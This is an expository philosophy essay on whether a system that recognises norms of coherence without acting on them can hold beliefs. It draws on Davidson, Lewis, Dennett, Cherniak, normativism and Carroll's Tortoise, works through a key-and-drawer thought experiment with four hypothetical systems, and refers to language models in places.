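# Whether a system that recognises norms of coherence but does not act on them can have beliefs

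## What is the difference between not grasping a norm and not acting on it?

A person believes something when she takes it to be so, for example that it is raining. Philosophers judge beliefs by two norms: beliefs should fit the world, and they should fit one another. Everyone sometimes falls short of these norms and still has beliefs, but many philosophers hold that there is a limit to how far someone can fall short. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a creature whose behaviour shows too little consistency has no thoughts to interpret.

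A system can violate a norm of coherence without recognising that anything is wrong, or it can recognise the fault, admit it, and carry on as before. Does this difference affect whether the system has beliefs? The question arises for people with delusions or superstitions, for animals, and more recently for language models, the neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer as an assistant.

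Much depends on whether a norm is a condition for being a certain kind of thing or only for being a good one. Having a blade is a constitutive condition on knives, but being sharp is not, because a blunt knife is still a knife. Philosophers disagree about whether a system must be consistent, or at least somewhat ready to restore consistency, to have beliefs at all or only to believe well. Some reject the question. Camila Hernandez Flowerman sorts the field into those who deny that belief has norms in any sense, "mere constitutivists", who allow a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and normativists, who give it more force. She argues that language models have no beliefs if either the constitutivists or the normativists are right.

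### Fitting the world and fitting together

A norm of correspondence is a standard for how beliefs fit the world. Beliefs should be true, and so they should change with the evidence. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) show what is special about belief by comparing it with imagining. Someone who falsely believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen, whereas imagining it would not in itself be a mistake. A belief can also follow the evidence and still be false, as when someone believes a reliable friend who says that she left the key in the drawer, but a burglar has since taken it.

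A norm of coherence is a standard for how beliefs fit one another. The simplest forbids believing both a claim and its denial, for instance that Paris is in France and that it is not. The norm need not settle which belief to give up. Hofweber and colleagues justify it by arguing that the world contains no contradictions, so beliefs that aim to represent the world should contain none either. Meeting the norm guarantees very little, since a well-made novel is coherent too. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) similarly argues that focusing on coherence alone in statistics and AI leaves out important parts of rationality.

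The two names come from Davidson, who used them for assumptions that an interpreter makes about a speaker of an unknown language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, under the Principle of Coherence the interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically, and under the Principle of Correspondence she assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place. Much the same pair appears in work on AI. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reports that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) include accuracy and coherence among the conditions that a language model's internal state must meet to count as a belief.

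Beliefs also vary in strength, and a credence is that strength expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Hofweber and colleagues stress that a credence differs from a belief about probabilities. A person can be 99% confident that Paris is in France without having any view about the "chance" that it is. Both can be incoherent. Someone who believes that the probability of rain is 90% and the probability of no rain is 60% has beliefs about probability that clash. The usual standard for credences is probabilism, the view that they should obey the axioms of probability theory, which implies that a person's credences in a claim and in its denial should add up to 1.

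Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.7 that the key is in the drawer and a credence of 0.5 that it is not, which add up to 1.2, more than 1. To show what is wrong with such credences, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of subjective probability between the wars, tied credences to bets. If Ana's credence in a claim is 0.7, she regards 70p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. So she should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket that pays out if the key is in the drawer and 50p for one that pays out if it is not.

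| | The key is in the drawer | The key is not in the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 70p ticket on "in the drawer" | wins 30p | loses 70p |
| 50p ticket on "not in the drawer" | loses 50p | wins 50p |
| Both tickets together | loses 20p | loses 20p |

She pays £1.20, gets £1 back, and loses 20p wherever the key is. In general, if her two credences are *a* and *b*, the tickets cost *a* + *b* and return exactly 1, so her loss is *a* + *b* − 1. She also loses if the sum is less than 1, because a bookmaker can then buy the tickets from her, so only a sum of exactly 1 protects her. With credences of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, she sells the pair for 90p and has to pay out £1.

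The argument assumes that Ana will trade at any price she thinks fair and will take the two bets together. Real people are often unwilling to do either. The loss is best read as a symptom, because her credences would clash just as much if nobody ever offered her a ticket. The loss also doesn't depend on whether she foresees it. Ana may never add up the prices, or she may add them up, see that she will lose 20p, and still find each price fair.

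### The key and the drawer

Suppose there are four systems, which might be people, animals that can answer in some way, or machines. Each has said "the key is in the drawer" and "the drawer is empty" about the same drawer at the same time. The two sentences cannot both be true, which is enough to breach coherence, though they are not strictly a claim and its denial, since both would be false if the drawer held only a pen. An experimenter then shows each system its two answers side by side.

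The *blind* system sees no conflict. Asked whether both sentences can be true, it says that they can.

The *unmoved* system agrees that its two statements can't both be true and that it made both. But it still answers "in the drawer" when asked where the key is, and "nothing" when asked what is in the drawer.

The *correcting* system admits the conflict and withdraws one of its answers, but it may withdraw the wrong one. If the drawer is empty and the system keeps "the key is in the drawer", it meets the norm of coherence but not the norm of correspondence.

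The *retrained* system does not recognise the conflict either. Its developers then train it on many sentences about the empty drawer until it stops producing the sentence about the key, so it becomes consistent without ever recognising that it was inconsistent.

| | Does not revise | Revises |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not recognise the conflict** | Blind: repeats both answers and sees nothing wrong | Retrained: drops one answer without ever noticing a clash |
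| **Recognises the conflict** | Unmoved: admits the clash and repeats both answers | Correcting: admits the clash and withdraws one answer |

Philosophers seem to have no settled pair of words for the contrast between the rows and the columns. Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, calls states such as imagining both evidence-insensitive and evidence-unresponsive, without distinguishing the two. Here, a system is *insensitive* if it does not register a breach of a norm even when someone points out the conflict, and *unresponsive* if it does not revise its beliefs or conduct as the norm requires, whether or not it recognises the norm. The blind system is both, while the unmoved system is only unresponsive. The retrained system is insensitive but not unresponsive, because its answers do change as the norm requires, whatever the reason.

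A believer counts as insensitive to a norm of coherence only if it keeps conflicting beliefs even when someone puts the conflict before it. In an example that Bergamaschi Ganapini discusses, the philosopher David Lewis believed that a certain street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never considered the three beliefs together, and presumably he would have given one up as soon as he did, so the example shows inattention rather than insensitivity.

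Insensitivity also raises a doubt about whether the norm applies at all. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, who fail to live up to norms that apply to them, from the arational, to which no such norms apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. The blind system could be either, and we can't tell which from its answers about the key. Social scientists have faced a related puzzle with strange behaviour in other cultures, and *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) draws on their methods to work out when a language model's behaviour should be called irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

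The unmoved system is the more awkward case, because some accounts of incoherence seem to rule it out. According to Worsnip, in *What is (In)coherence?*, two attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds both is disposed to give one up under full transparency, which means roughly that she knows she holds both. If that is right, a system with no such disposition has something other than two clashing beliefs. Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that the account does not cover every combination of attitudes, and that it makes an agent incoherent merely for being in a single state. Fullhart and Martinez, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, defend a rival account on which attitudes cohere just when they could all fit the world at once. That definition doesn't mention the believer's dispositions, so it doesn't rule out a system that holds both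 beliefs about the drawer, knows that it does, and never gives up either.

### Four grades of recognition

To say that a system "recognises" a norm can mean at least four things.

1. *Stating the norm.* The system can say that nobody should claim both that a thing is in a drawer and that the drawer is empty.
2. *Spotting someone else's breach.* Given a witness statement that contains both claims, it points out the clash.
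3. *Spotting its own breach.* It picks out the clash between two things that it has itself said.
4. *Treating its own breach as a reason to change.* The clash counts, for the system, against leaving its answers as they are.

Being able to state a norm of coherence and being able to detect a violation of it are separate abilities. Many people can state the rule against contradiction but miss a contradiction in their own political views. A creature might also be troubled by a clash in its own attitudes without being able to state any rule. Bergamaschi Ganapini allows for this, since she holds that detection can be automatic and need not be conscious. She cites evidence that children and non-human animals feel discomfort at conflicting attitudes.

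The unmoved system, as described, reaches the third grade. It may also reach the fourth, because treating something as a reason is not the same as acting on it. A smoker can count the risk of cancer as a reason to stop and still smoke. If the unmoved system hedges, looks for a way to make both answers true, or avoids the subject of drawers, then it treats the clash as some reason to change its answers. If it admits the clash only as it would any other fact, it has stopped at the third grade.

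Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that the mark of a belief is how the believer reacts to a fault in it once she has detected it. The reaction need not be a good one, and even explaining away the contrary evidence or becoming more stubborn counts. Her example of a state that fails this test is Andrew's superstition. He seems persuaded that people who clink glasses without looking each other in the eye face seven years of bad sex, but he also says he knows this is false and feels little pressure to resolve the conflict. She concludes that his superstition is not a belief. On her view, then, a system that recognises an incoherence without correcting it could still have beliefs if the incoherence troubled it, but not if it didn't care.

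Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, sets a different test, for whether an AI system is committed to a norm firmly enough to be responsible for what it does. He asks whether the system can keep performing as well as its resources allow by making appropriate changes to itself. By that test, admitting a failure to follow a norm would count for little if the system did not then change.

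### Telling the systems apart

An observer cannot tell the blind system from the unmoved one from their answers about the key and the drawer alone, because both give the same pair of answers before the experimenter steps in and the same pair afterwards. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, thinks it worth attributing beliefs to a system when its behaviour is coherent enough to support inferences about what it will try to do. An observer cannot infer from either system's answers whether it would look for the key in the drawer.

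A system that grasps a norm but doesn't act on it can be told apart from one that doesn't grasp it only by its admission that its answers conflict, and a system can make that admission without grasping the norm. It may have learnt that "no" is the usual reply to "can both of these be true?". If so, it will also say "no" to compatible pairs, such as "the key is in the drawer" and "the drawer is unlocked", so mixing these with real conflicts will expose it. Conversely, a system that grasps the norm may appear not to, because it registers the conflict but has been instructed not to comment on earlier answers.

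A stronger test is whether the clash affects anything other than the two answers. Suppose that both systems share Ana's prices and are offered her tickets on the condition that they buy both or neither. The blind system finds 70p and 50p fair, so it pays £1.20. A system that registers that only one ticket can pay has a reason to refuse the package, even if it still quotes the same two prices. If the unmoved system refuses, its recognition of the clash has affected what it does. If it buys, that recognition seems to have had no effect, and little distinguishes it from the blind system.

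Even if the system refused to revise its answers, the reason would remain open. It may have a masked capacity, an ability it does not exercise because something interferes, as a glass packed in foam is still fragile though the foam keeps it from breaking. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) draws on the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who argue that a mind can have a rule of inference built into it even if systematic performance errors mean that only a small share of its actual transitions follow the rule. Frequent failure is therefore weak evidence that the capacity is missing. This matters for a view like Grace Helton's, which holds that a belief must be *capable* of rational revision but accepts that people often fail to revise despite excellent evidence.

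We can test for a masked capacity by removing whatever we suspect is masking it. Suppose the unmoved system has orders to answer each question from a separate file. If we lift the orders, give it no new information about the key, and it now withdraws an answer, it had the capacity all along. The blind system would carry on as before after the same change. If the unmoved system still withdraws nothing once every plausible obstacle is gone, the claim that its capacity is masked begins to look ad hoc.

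The retrained and correcting systems pose the reverse problem, since both end up consistent, so it helps to ask what kind of intervention produced the change. Gottlieb and colleagues borrow an example from Mandelbaum: a person who has vomited after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, and learning that the fish was poisoned does not remove the feeling. Repeated exposure to the smell without the sickness may remove it (extinction), and so may pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). If only such methods, and not reasons, can directly change a step from one thought to another, Gottlieb and colleagues count the step as an association, not an inference. The retrained system changed through something very like extinction.

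A new case should show the difference. Suppose both systems say that the letter is in the envelope and that the envelope is empty, and are then shown the contradiction. The correcting system withdraws one of the answers, while the retrained one keeps both, as it did before retraining. If the retraining was broad enough to cover every such case, this test fails, and we have to ask whether the system can ever change its answer because of something it has been told. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models cannot, at least not in the way that reasons change an inference. They apply this even to arguing with a model in a chat, though they call that case especially tricky to classify.

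## Why would having beliefs depend on being rational?

An observer who could tell all four systems apart would still not know whether any of them believes that the key is in the drawer. According to interpretationism, a view some philosophers hold, a system's beliefs are whatever the best rational interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. This implies that a system too disordered to interpret has no beliefs. The main argument for interpretationism starts with a stranger whose language nobody has translated.

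### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson set out the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and returned to it a year later in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning". In his example, a man called Kurt holds the sentence "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. An interpreter who knows no German wants to find out what the sentence means and what Kurt believes, but she needs to know each to work out the other. Almost any meaning will fit if she attributes a strange enough belief to Kurt. The sentence could mean that it is raining, and Kurt believes that it is, or it could mean that it is snowing, and Kurt has mistaken the rain for snow.

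Davidson's solution, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, is for the interpreter to assume that most of Kurt's beliefs are true by her own standards, and to use that assumption to work out what his words mean. This assumption is called the principle of charity. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" whenever it rains and rejects it in sunshine, she takes it to mean that it is raining. Davidson thought that nobody could interpret a speaker without the principle, so it has little to do with kindness, despite its name.

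The interpreter also has to assume that Kurt is largely consistent. Davidson described her as treating her own logic as "a grid to be fitted on to the language in one fell swoop" (quoted in O'Brien 2006, *Gullible Yet Intelligible*). She can translate "nicht" as "not" because Kurt accepts "Es regnet nicht" when he rejects "Es regnet". If he accepted both sentences in all weathers, she would have no evidence that "nicht" expressed denial, and little reason to think that "Es regnet" was about rain. W. V. Quine, whose work on translation Davidson built on, noticed that we also assume consistency in speakers of our own language. When an English speaker answers "yes and no", we assume that he is taking the question in two senses.

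The argument so far concerns only what an interpreter must assume. A critic could accept it and still say that a hopelessly muddled Kurt has plenty of beliefs that nobody will ever discover. Ruling that out requires the further premise that there is nothing more to having a belief than what an interpreter with all the evidence could find. Davidson came close to this when he wrote that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences". If that role is all there is to a belief, a state that never makes sense of anyone's choices isn't a belief. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, which quotes the remark, objects that Davidson begins with this view of the mind and that interpretation does not support it.

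Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, a paper that shares Davidson's title, imagines an interpreter who already knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including Karl's history and what he would do in situations that never arise. Lewis uses her only to dramatise the question of how the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes what he does, not how anyone could find out what he believes. He presupposes that the physical facts do determine Karl's beliefs, so that two physically identical Karls with identical histories could not differ in what they believe. Someone who thinks that beliefs could vary independently of all such facts will reject this presupposition, but Lewis regards it as a very modest form of materialism.

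Lewis uses six principles from our ordinary understanding of people to get from the physical facts to Karl's beliefs. Four of them govern Karl's language and its connection with his attitudes. The two that matter most here are Charity and Rationalization. Under Lewis's version of Charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the mistakes she would have made herself given his evidence and training. Rationalization requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to spell this out with expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. Karl should be interpreted as doing whatever has the highest expected utility. Lewis notes that this requires Karl's attitudes to be coherent enough for expected utilities to be compared.

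Ana had incoherent credences of 0.7 that the key is in the drawer and 0.5 that it is not. One of her tickets pays £1 if the key is in the drawer, and the other pays £1 if it is not. Suppose she cares only about money, values every penny equally, and has to choose between the pair of tickets and £1.10 in cash. If she values the tickets separately, they are worth 70p + 50p = £1.20, so she should take them. If she values them as a pair, they pay £1 wherever the key is, so she should take the cash. Whichever she chooses, an interpreter can't explain her choice as the better option given her beliefs and desires.

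But the two methods disagree only over a limited range of cash offers. If the offer is 90p, both favour the tickets, and if it is £1.50, both favour the cash. When credences *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, the methods disagree only if the offer is between £1 and £(*a* + *b*). That range is 20p wide for Ana, and would be £1 wide for someone completely certain of both claims.

Interpretation therefore gets harder as incoherence increases, so Lewis counts a set of states as someone's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it "more or less conforms" to the principles of interpretation. He adds that nearly every human being has such a set, which is an empirical claim, though one so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

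### Belief as a tool of prediction

Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict behaviour. We can sometimes predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. A third method, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this method reliably predicts much of its behaviour. If Ben wants milk and believes that the shop shuts at five, we expect him to set out before five. We would have no basis for this prediction if his beliefs and desires had no rational connection with what he did.

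In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) explains that Davidson's best interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most intelligible, while Dennett's is the one that best predicts them. Dennett allows that two interpretations could predict someone equally well over the long run and still disagree about an important belief. He says no deeper fact would then make one of them right, though he expects this to be very rare in practice. Davidson thought that one of the two would always make better sense of the person.

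Both methods could work well for most of the unmoved system's behaviour even if they failed in the case of the key, which raises the question of how incoherent a system can be and still have beliefs.

### How much rationality?

On the most demanding reading, a believer's beliefs are all consistent and include everything that follows from them. No human meets this standard. Checking 100 logically independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 40 trillion years at a billion rows a second. Because the standard requires complete conformity to the norm of coherence, recognising the norm has no role in it, as a system that meets the standard has no breaches to notice.

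Davidson and Lewis ask only for rationality for the most part. Davidson's reason for allowing lapses is that we can identify a lapse only against a background of beliefs that hang together. This too is a demand for conformity. A creature whose beliefs fitted together well would be easy to interpret even if it had never noticed a misfit in its life, so the argument from interpretation gives no reason to require recognition as well. (Davidson did want something more, but he had a separate argument for it, that a believer needs the concept of error.)

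Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Because people have limited time and memory, he required a believer to make at least some of the feasible inferences that would serve its aims, and sometimes to remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. A believer must therefore conform to norms of coherence to some extent, by actually repairing inconsistencies. The standard requires recognition only to the extent that a system must register an inconsistency to repair it.

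The three standards treat the unmoved system differently, depending on how far its trouble spreads.

| Standard | Unmoved only about the drawer | Unmoved by any clash, ever |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Fails | Fails if it has even one clash |
| Rationality for the most part | Passes | Passes if its clashes are few, fails if they are everywhere |
| Minimal rationality | Passes | Fails, because it never repairs anything |

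Cherniak's standard is stricter in at least one respect. A system that has very few inconsistencies but would never remove any of them is mostly rational, yet it fails his test.

Recognition that leads to nothing doesn't count towards having beliefs on any of the three. Even so, an interpreter can't ignore the unmoved system's admission that its answers clash, because the admission is behaviour she has to explain. If she concludes that the system believes its answers to be incompatible, she will find it harder to say that it believes both. She may follow Quine and look for another reading, on which the system is merely reciting one answer or has two drawers in mind. She has less reason to do this with the blind system. So on this approach, recognition could count against crediting the unmoved system with both beliefs.

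### Mistakes over change, and a city of contradictions

Stephen Stich objected in 1981 that we interpret irrational people all the time. His example was a boy with a lemonade stand who charges 12 cents, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. We understand that he got his sums wrong without having to interpret him as rational. Stich thought that when we talk about people's beliefs in everyday life, we don't assume that they are rational.

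Dennett replied that we run into trouble when we try to say exactly what the boy believed. Perhaps he thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the lemonade cost 14 cents, or that he was handing over 13. There may be no fact that favours one of these over the others. This is a fair point about the moment of the mistake, but in making it Dennett concedes that we have no difficulty interpreting the boy in general. Henderson's (1987) reply, in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, is more favourable to Stich. He argues that interpreters need charity to construct a first rough translation, but can attribute irrationality once they have one. We can tell that the boy has slipped because we already know that he understands prices and coins.

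Lewis makes room for irrational individuals in a different way. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. The state may do something else in a defective calculator, but Lewis says that the number is still in the register. Similarly, Karl might believe that he is a fool, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief, provided that he is in the state that amounts to it in other people. Lewis insists that such cases must be exceptional. A confused human being's states can count as beliefs because of what those states do in other people, but a creature whose entire kind is confused cannot have beliefs in this way.

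Both replies rely on a background of order, and O'Brien tries to describe believers who lack it. He imagines a city called Gullible, where trust is the highest virtue and the citizens expel anyone who doubts another person's word. Everyone believes whatever they hear. Then some tourists start telling lies for fun, and the Gulliblians soon hold contradictory beliefs on many subjects. For example, they believe that the world is round because of their own investigations, and also that it is flat because the tourists told them so.

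O'Brien maintains that we could still tell what the Gulliblians believe. A Gulliblian argues passionately that meat is murder, then eats steak tartare. He says he expects no rain but takes his raincoat. He is aware of at most one of the conflicting beliefs at a time and acts on whichever is uppermost in his mind, though he sometimes hesitates as first one and then the other comes to mind. We can make sense of this behaviour because we know his moral code and can imagine living by it. O'Brien concludes that being intelligible does not depend on being consistent. If someone suggests that the Gulliblians don't really believe what the tourists say, he answers that he can stipulate as much conviction as anyone likes. If someone objects that nobody *could* believe both a claim and its denial, he answers that beliefs must stand in some logical relations to one another, but no particular set is required.

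Davidson's best reply is that O'Brien has left the Gulliblians more coherent than he acknowledges. We can treat the raincoat as a sign that the man expects rain only if he wants to stay dry and believes that raincoats keep people dry. If the tourists had changed those beliefs too, we could infer nothing from the coat. While a belief is active, it also guides the Gulliblian in the ordinary way. The story does cast doubt on the idea that most of a person's beliefs must be consistent with all the rest. It may be enough that the beliefs active at any one time fit together. But the story doesn't show that we could interpret people whose active beliefs didn't fit together.

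The Gulliblians are also inattentive rather than insensitive, since they never consider both beliefs at once. Suppose we extend O'Brien's story so that a visitor tells one of them that two things he has learnt from his neighbours can't both be true. He believes whatever he hears, so he believes this. But giving up either belief would mean distrusting a neighbour, which his code forbids. He becomes an unmoved believer whose reasons we understand. If he still has both beliefs after the conversation, then a person can recognise that two of his beliefs clash, decline to act on it, and still hold both, at least if he has a motive we can understand.

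### The priest and the deacon

Curry accepts that beliefs exist only in relation to interpretations, but he denies that every interpretation has to meet the same standard. He describes a Catholic parishioner who attends Mass every Sunday and professes the Creed, but has told her Bible study group that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her priest and her deacon agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon says that she does not believe in the resurrection, because he expects believers to accept their pastors' teaching with docility. The priest says that she does, because he regards thoughtful participation in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief.

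Curry thinks that both men may be right. Each has his own model of what it is like to hold this belief, and the parishioner fits one model but not the other. He compares them to a human and a bear who see the same object in different colours, though neither misperceives it. In support, he cites research suggesting that models of belief vary between and within cultures. He also points out that people attribute beliefs for many purposes besides understanding and predicting one another, such as passing judgement or impressing their friends.

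A follower of Davidson can answer that, if Curry is right, the priest and the deacon aren't disagreeing, any more than two people disagree when one says that water freezes at 32°F and the other says 0°C. Yet the priest and the deacon seem to disagree, and they would counsel the parishioner differently as a result. Davidson held that anyone who attributes beliefs must assume there is a shared fact that they could be wrong about. Curry also concedes that evolution and upbringing give people very similar models, so the priest and the deacon agree about nearly everything else the parishioner believes. Curry's argument is strongest for borderline cases. It does not show that someone whose behaviour had no order would fit anyone's model.

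A system that recognises norms of coherence but does not act on them may well be a borderline case of belief. One observer's model of believing that the key is in the drawer might include giving up that answer after seeing that it conflicts with another. A second observer's model might require only that the system give the answer sincerely and often. On Curry's view, there need be no further fact about which observer is right.

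### Being under a norm and keeping to it

Normativists offer another reason to connect belief with rationality, one that doesn't depend on interpreters. They hold that certain norms apply to belief by its nature. Ralph Wedgwood argued in 2002 that a belief is correct if and only if what the person believes is true, and that nothing could be a belief unless this standard applied to it. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argued in 2005 from the experience of making up one's mind. When Ana asks herself whether to believe that the key is in the drawer, she immediately finds herself asking whether the key is in the drawer. Shah and Velleman explained this by saying that the concept of belief contains the standard of truth, so anyone who uses the concept to ask what to believe has already accepted the standard.

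Being subject to a norm is different from conforming to it. A driver who does 50 in a 30 zone is subject to the speed limit but doesn't conform to it, while someone driving at 20 on a private track conforms without being subject to it. Neither requires recognising the norm, since a driver who missed the sign is still speeding. Normativism in its plainest form says only that believers are subject to the norm, so it allows a believer to break the norm repeatedly, which the argument from interpretation does not.

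Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has any norms of its own. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about how to cure diseases, but that is a moral duty. It doesn't show that there are special "doxastic" norms (ones that belong to belief as such), any more than the duty to drive carefully shows that there are special "automotive" ones. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief when nothing of value depends on the truth. He imagines a man called John who has an untreatable cancer but doesn't take the test for it, because he feels well and is confident that he is healthy. John's belief is false and unjustified, but Papineau says he has done nothing wrong if it makes no practical difference to anybody. On this view, calling a belief "unjustified" is like calling a chess move "weak", a criticism that assumes winning is worthwhile when sometimes it isn't.

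Normativists can reply that this misses their point, because truth could be a standard for belief whether or not anyone has a reason to meet it. The rules of chess are standards in this sense. They make the game chess, and a player who leaves her king in check has made an illegal move however little she cares about the game. But this reply leaves the normativist with something close to what Hernandez Flowerman calls mere constitutivism, and it would not worry Papineau, because his thesis is that no genuine "ought" follows from such a standard. Shah and Velleman's observation gives normativists a better reply. If John does ask himself whether he has cancer, he can't settle the matter by reflecting that it would be nicer not to have it, and Papineau's account of what is valuable for John does not explain why.

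Papineau credits Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss with a further objection, that a norm of truth can't guide anyone. To apply "believe this only if it is true", Ana must first decide whether it is true, and by then she has formed her belief. Papineau answers that the norm can still guide her indirectly, through advice such as "consult an expert". The objection does not apply to a norm of coherence, because the unmoved system can tell that it should not keep both of its answers without knowing where the key is. The system therefore has all the guidance the norm can give, but does not act on it.

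Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, rejects normativism for nearly the opposite reason to Papineau's. She thinks there is a norm of belief that nobody can opt out of, but denies that it comes from the nature of belief. A tennis serve is what it is because of the rules of a game that people invented. Schnurr finds it more natural to think of a belief as a state of the mind that no rule brings about, just as no rule makes a liquid boil. She also argues that any norm we could derive from the nature of belief would condemn the wrong things. If she is right, the unmoved system could break a strict norm of belief and still have both beliefs.

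Normativists have to say what makes a system subject to the norm. The footballer can be offside because he has joined a game, whereas no norm of coherence applies to a toaster. Normativists might say that the norm applies to whatever has beliefs. That may be true, but it can't help us decide whether the blind system or the unmoved one has any. They might say instead that a system comes under the norm by recognising it, which would include the unmoved system and probably exclude the blind one. Or they might require some disposition to follow the norm. That would exclude a system that no clash could move, but they would then have to say how strong the disposition must be, which Lewis specified only as "more or less".

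## Can a thinker accept a norm and still not be moved by it?

If recognising a norm were enough to bring a system under it, a system that recognised norms of coherence without acting on them would be a believer that breaks the rules. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue in *Mind* (1895) gives a reason to doubt that recognition is enough. In it, a tortoise agrees with every step of a proof but never accepts the conclusion. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

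### The Tortoise's notebook

The proof comes from Euclid. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, gives two premises and a conclusion, which amount to this:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z by logic alone. It points out that it has not yet accepted C, the rule that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does so as soon as he has written C in his notebook. He then says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise treats this as another claim to write down, D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It accepts D too, and asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles replies that logic would "take you by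 the throat", and the Tortoise has him write that down as E. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

Each new line has the form "if everything above is true, then Z". All these lines are true, but the Tortoise never accepts Z itself. To do so, it would have to draw the inference, which is different in kind from agreeing to another sentence.

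The Tortoise's fault changes during the conversation. At the start it doesn't accept C, so it resembles someone who can't see why Z follows. Achilles keeps treating every refusal as this kind of failure, which he calls "obtuseness", and supplies the truth that the Tortoise seems to have missed. By the time the Tortoise has accepted D, it sees everything there is to see and still doesn't accept Z. It is now unresponsive rather than insensitive, so supplying another truth can't help.

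The same thing can happen with a norm of coherence. Suppose the experimenter tells the unmoved system that it shouldn't keep both of its answers about the drawer, and it agrees. She adds that a system which shouldn't keep both answers should drop one, and it agrees with that too. She could keep adding rules, and the system could accept every one of them and still give both answers.

Someone might object that the Tortoise doesn't really accept C. On a common view, part of understanding "if" is being ready to infer Z from A, B and "if A and B, then Z". If the Tortoise would never make such an inference about anything, it says it accepts C but doesn't. But one missed inference can't show this, because people who understand "if" often miss inferences. The objection works only against a thinker that never makes such inferences, and Carroll tells us about just one proof.

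### Inferring because the premises support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian asks what the Tortoise would have to add to its agreement to make an inference. One of his examples is a habitually depressed man who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he has not inferred the second from the first. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) proposes the *taking condition*, under which someone infers only if he takes his premises to support his conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

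On Boghossian's account, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. Carroll's Tortoise meets only the first requirement. It accepts C, which is roughly the claim that premises A and B support the conclusion Z, but it does not draw Z on that basis. Being guided by a norm must therefore depend on the second requirement, which Boghossian finds very hard to explain. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief that serves as another premise, Carroll's regress starts again.

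Perhaps, then, to infer is to follow a rule. Boghossian considers the rule that one should answer any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. A woman who happens to reply at once only conforms to this rule. To follow it, she must reply because of it. But if she does so by having the rule in mind, noticing that an email has come and concluding that she must answer, she has made an inference. Following a rule would then require an inference, which would itself require following a rule, so nobody could ever begin.

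We could avoid the regress by saying that following a rule is just being disposed to do what it requires. Boghossian replies that this can't be right, because the rule is supposed to explain why a thinker has that disposition, and a disposition can't explain itself.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, prefer to drop the taking condition. They distinguish *taking* one thing to support another, which involves representing it as support, from *treating* it as support, which involves using it in a way that would be appropriate only if it were. They think inference may well need the second but not the first. Boghossian's own example of a child playing hide-and-seek helps their case. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that he must be behind the hedge. Luke may make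 this inference without having any concept of a premise or of support. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, use "taking" in a much weaker sense, in which a rule built into the architecture of a mind is enough for implicit taking. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that takings can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think people get by inference.

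If these critics are right, Luke is guided by a norm that the Tortoise only states, even though Luke could not state it himself. Luke obviously believes that Drew is behind the hedge, which suggests that guidance matters more to having beliefs than assent does.

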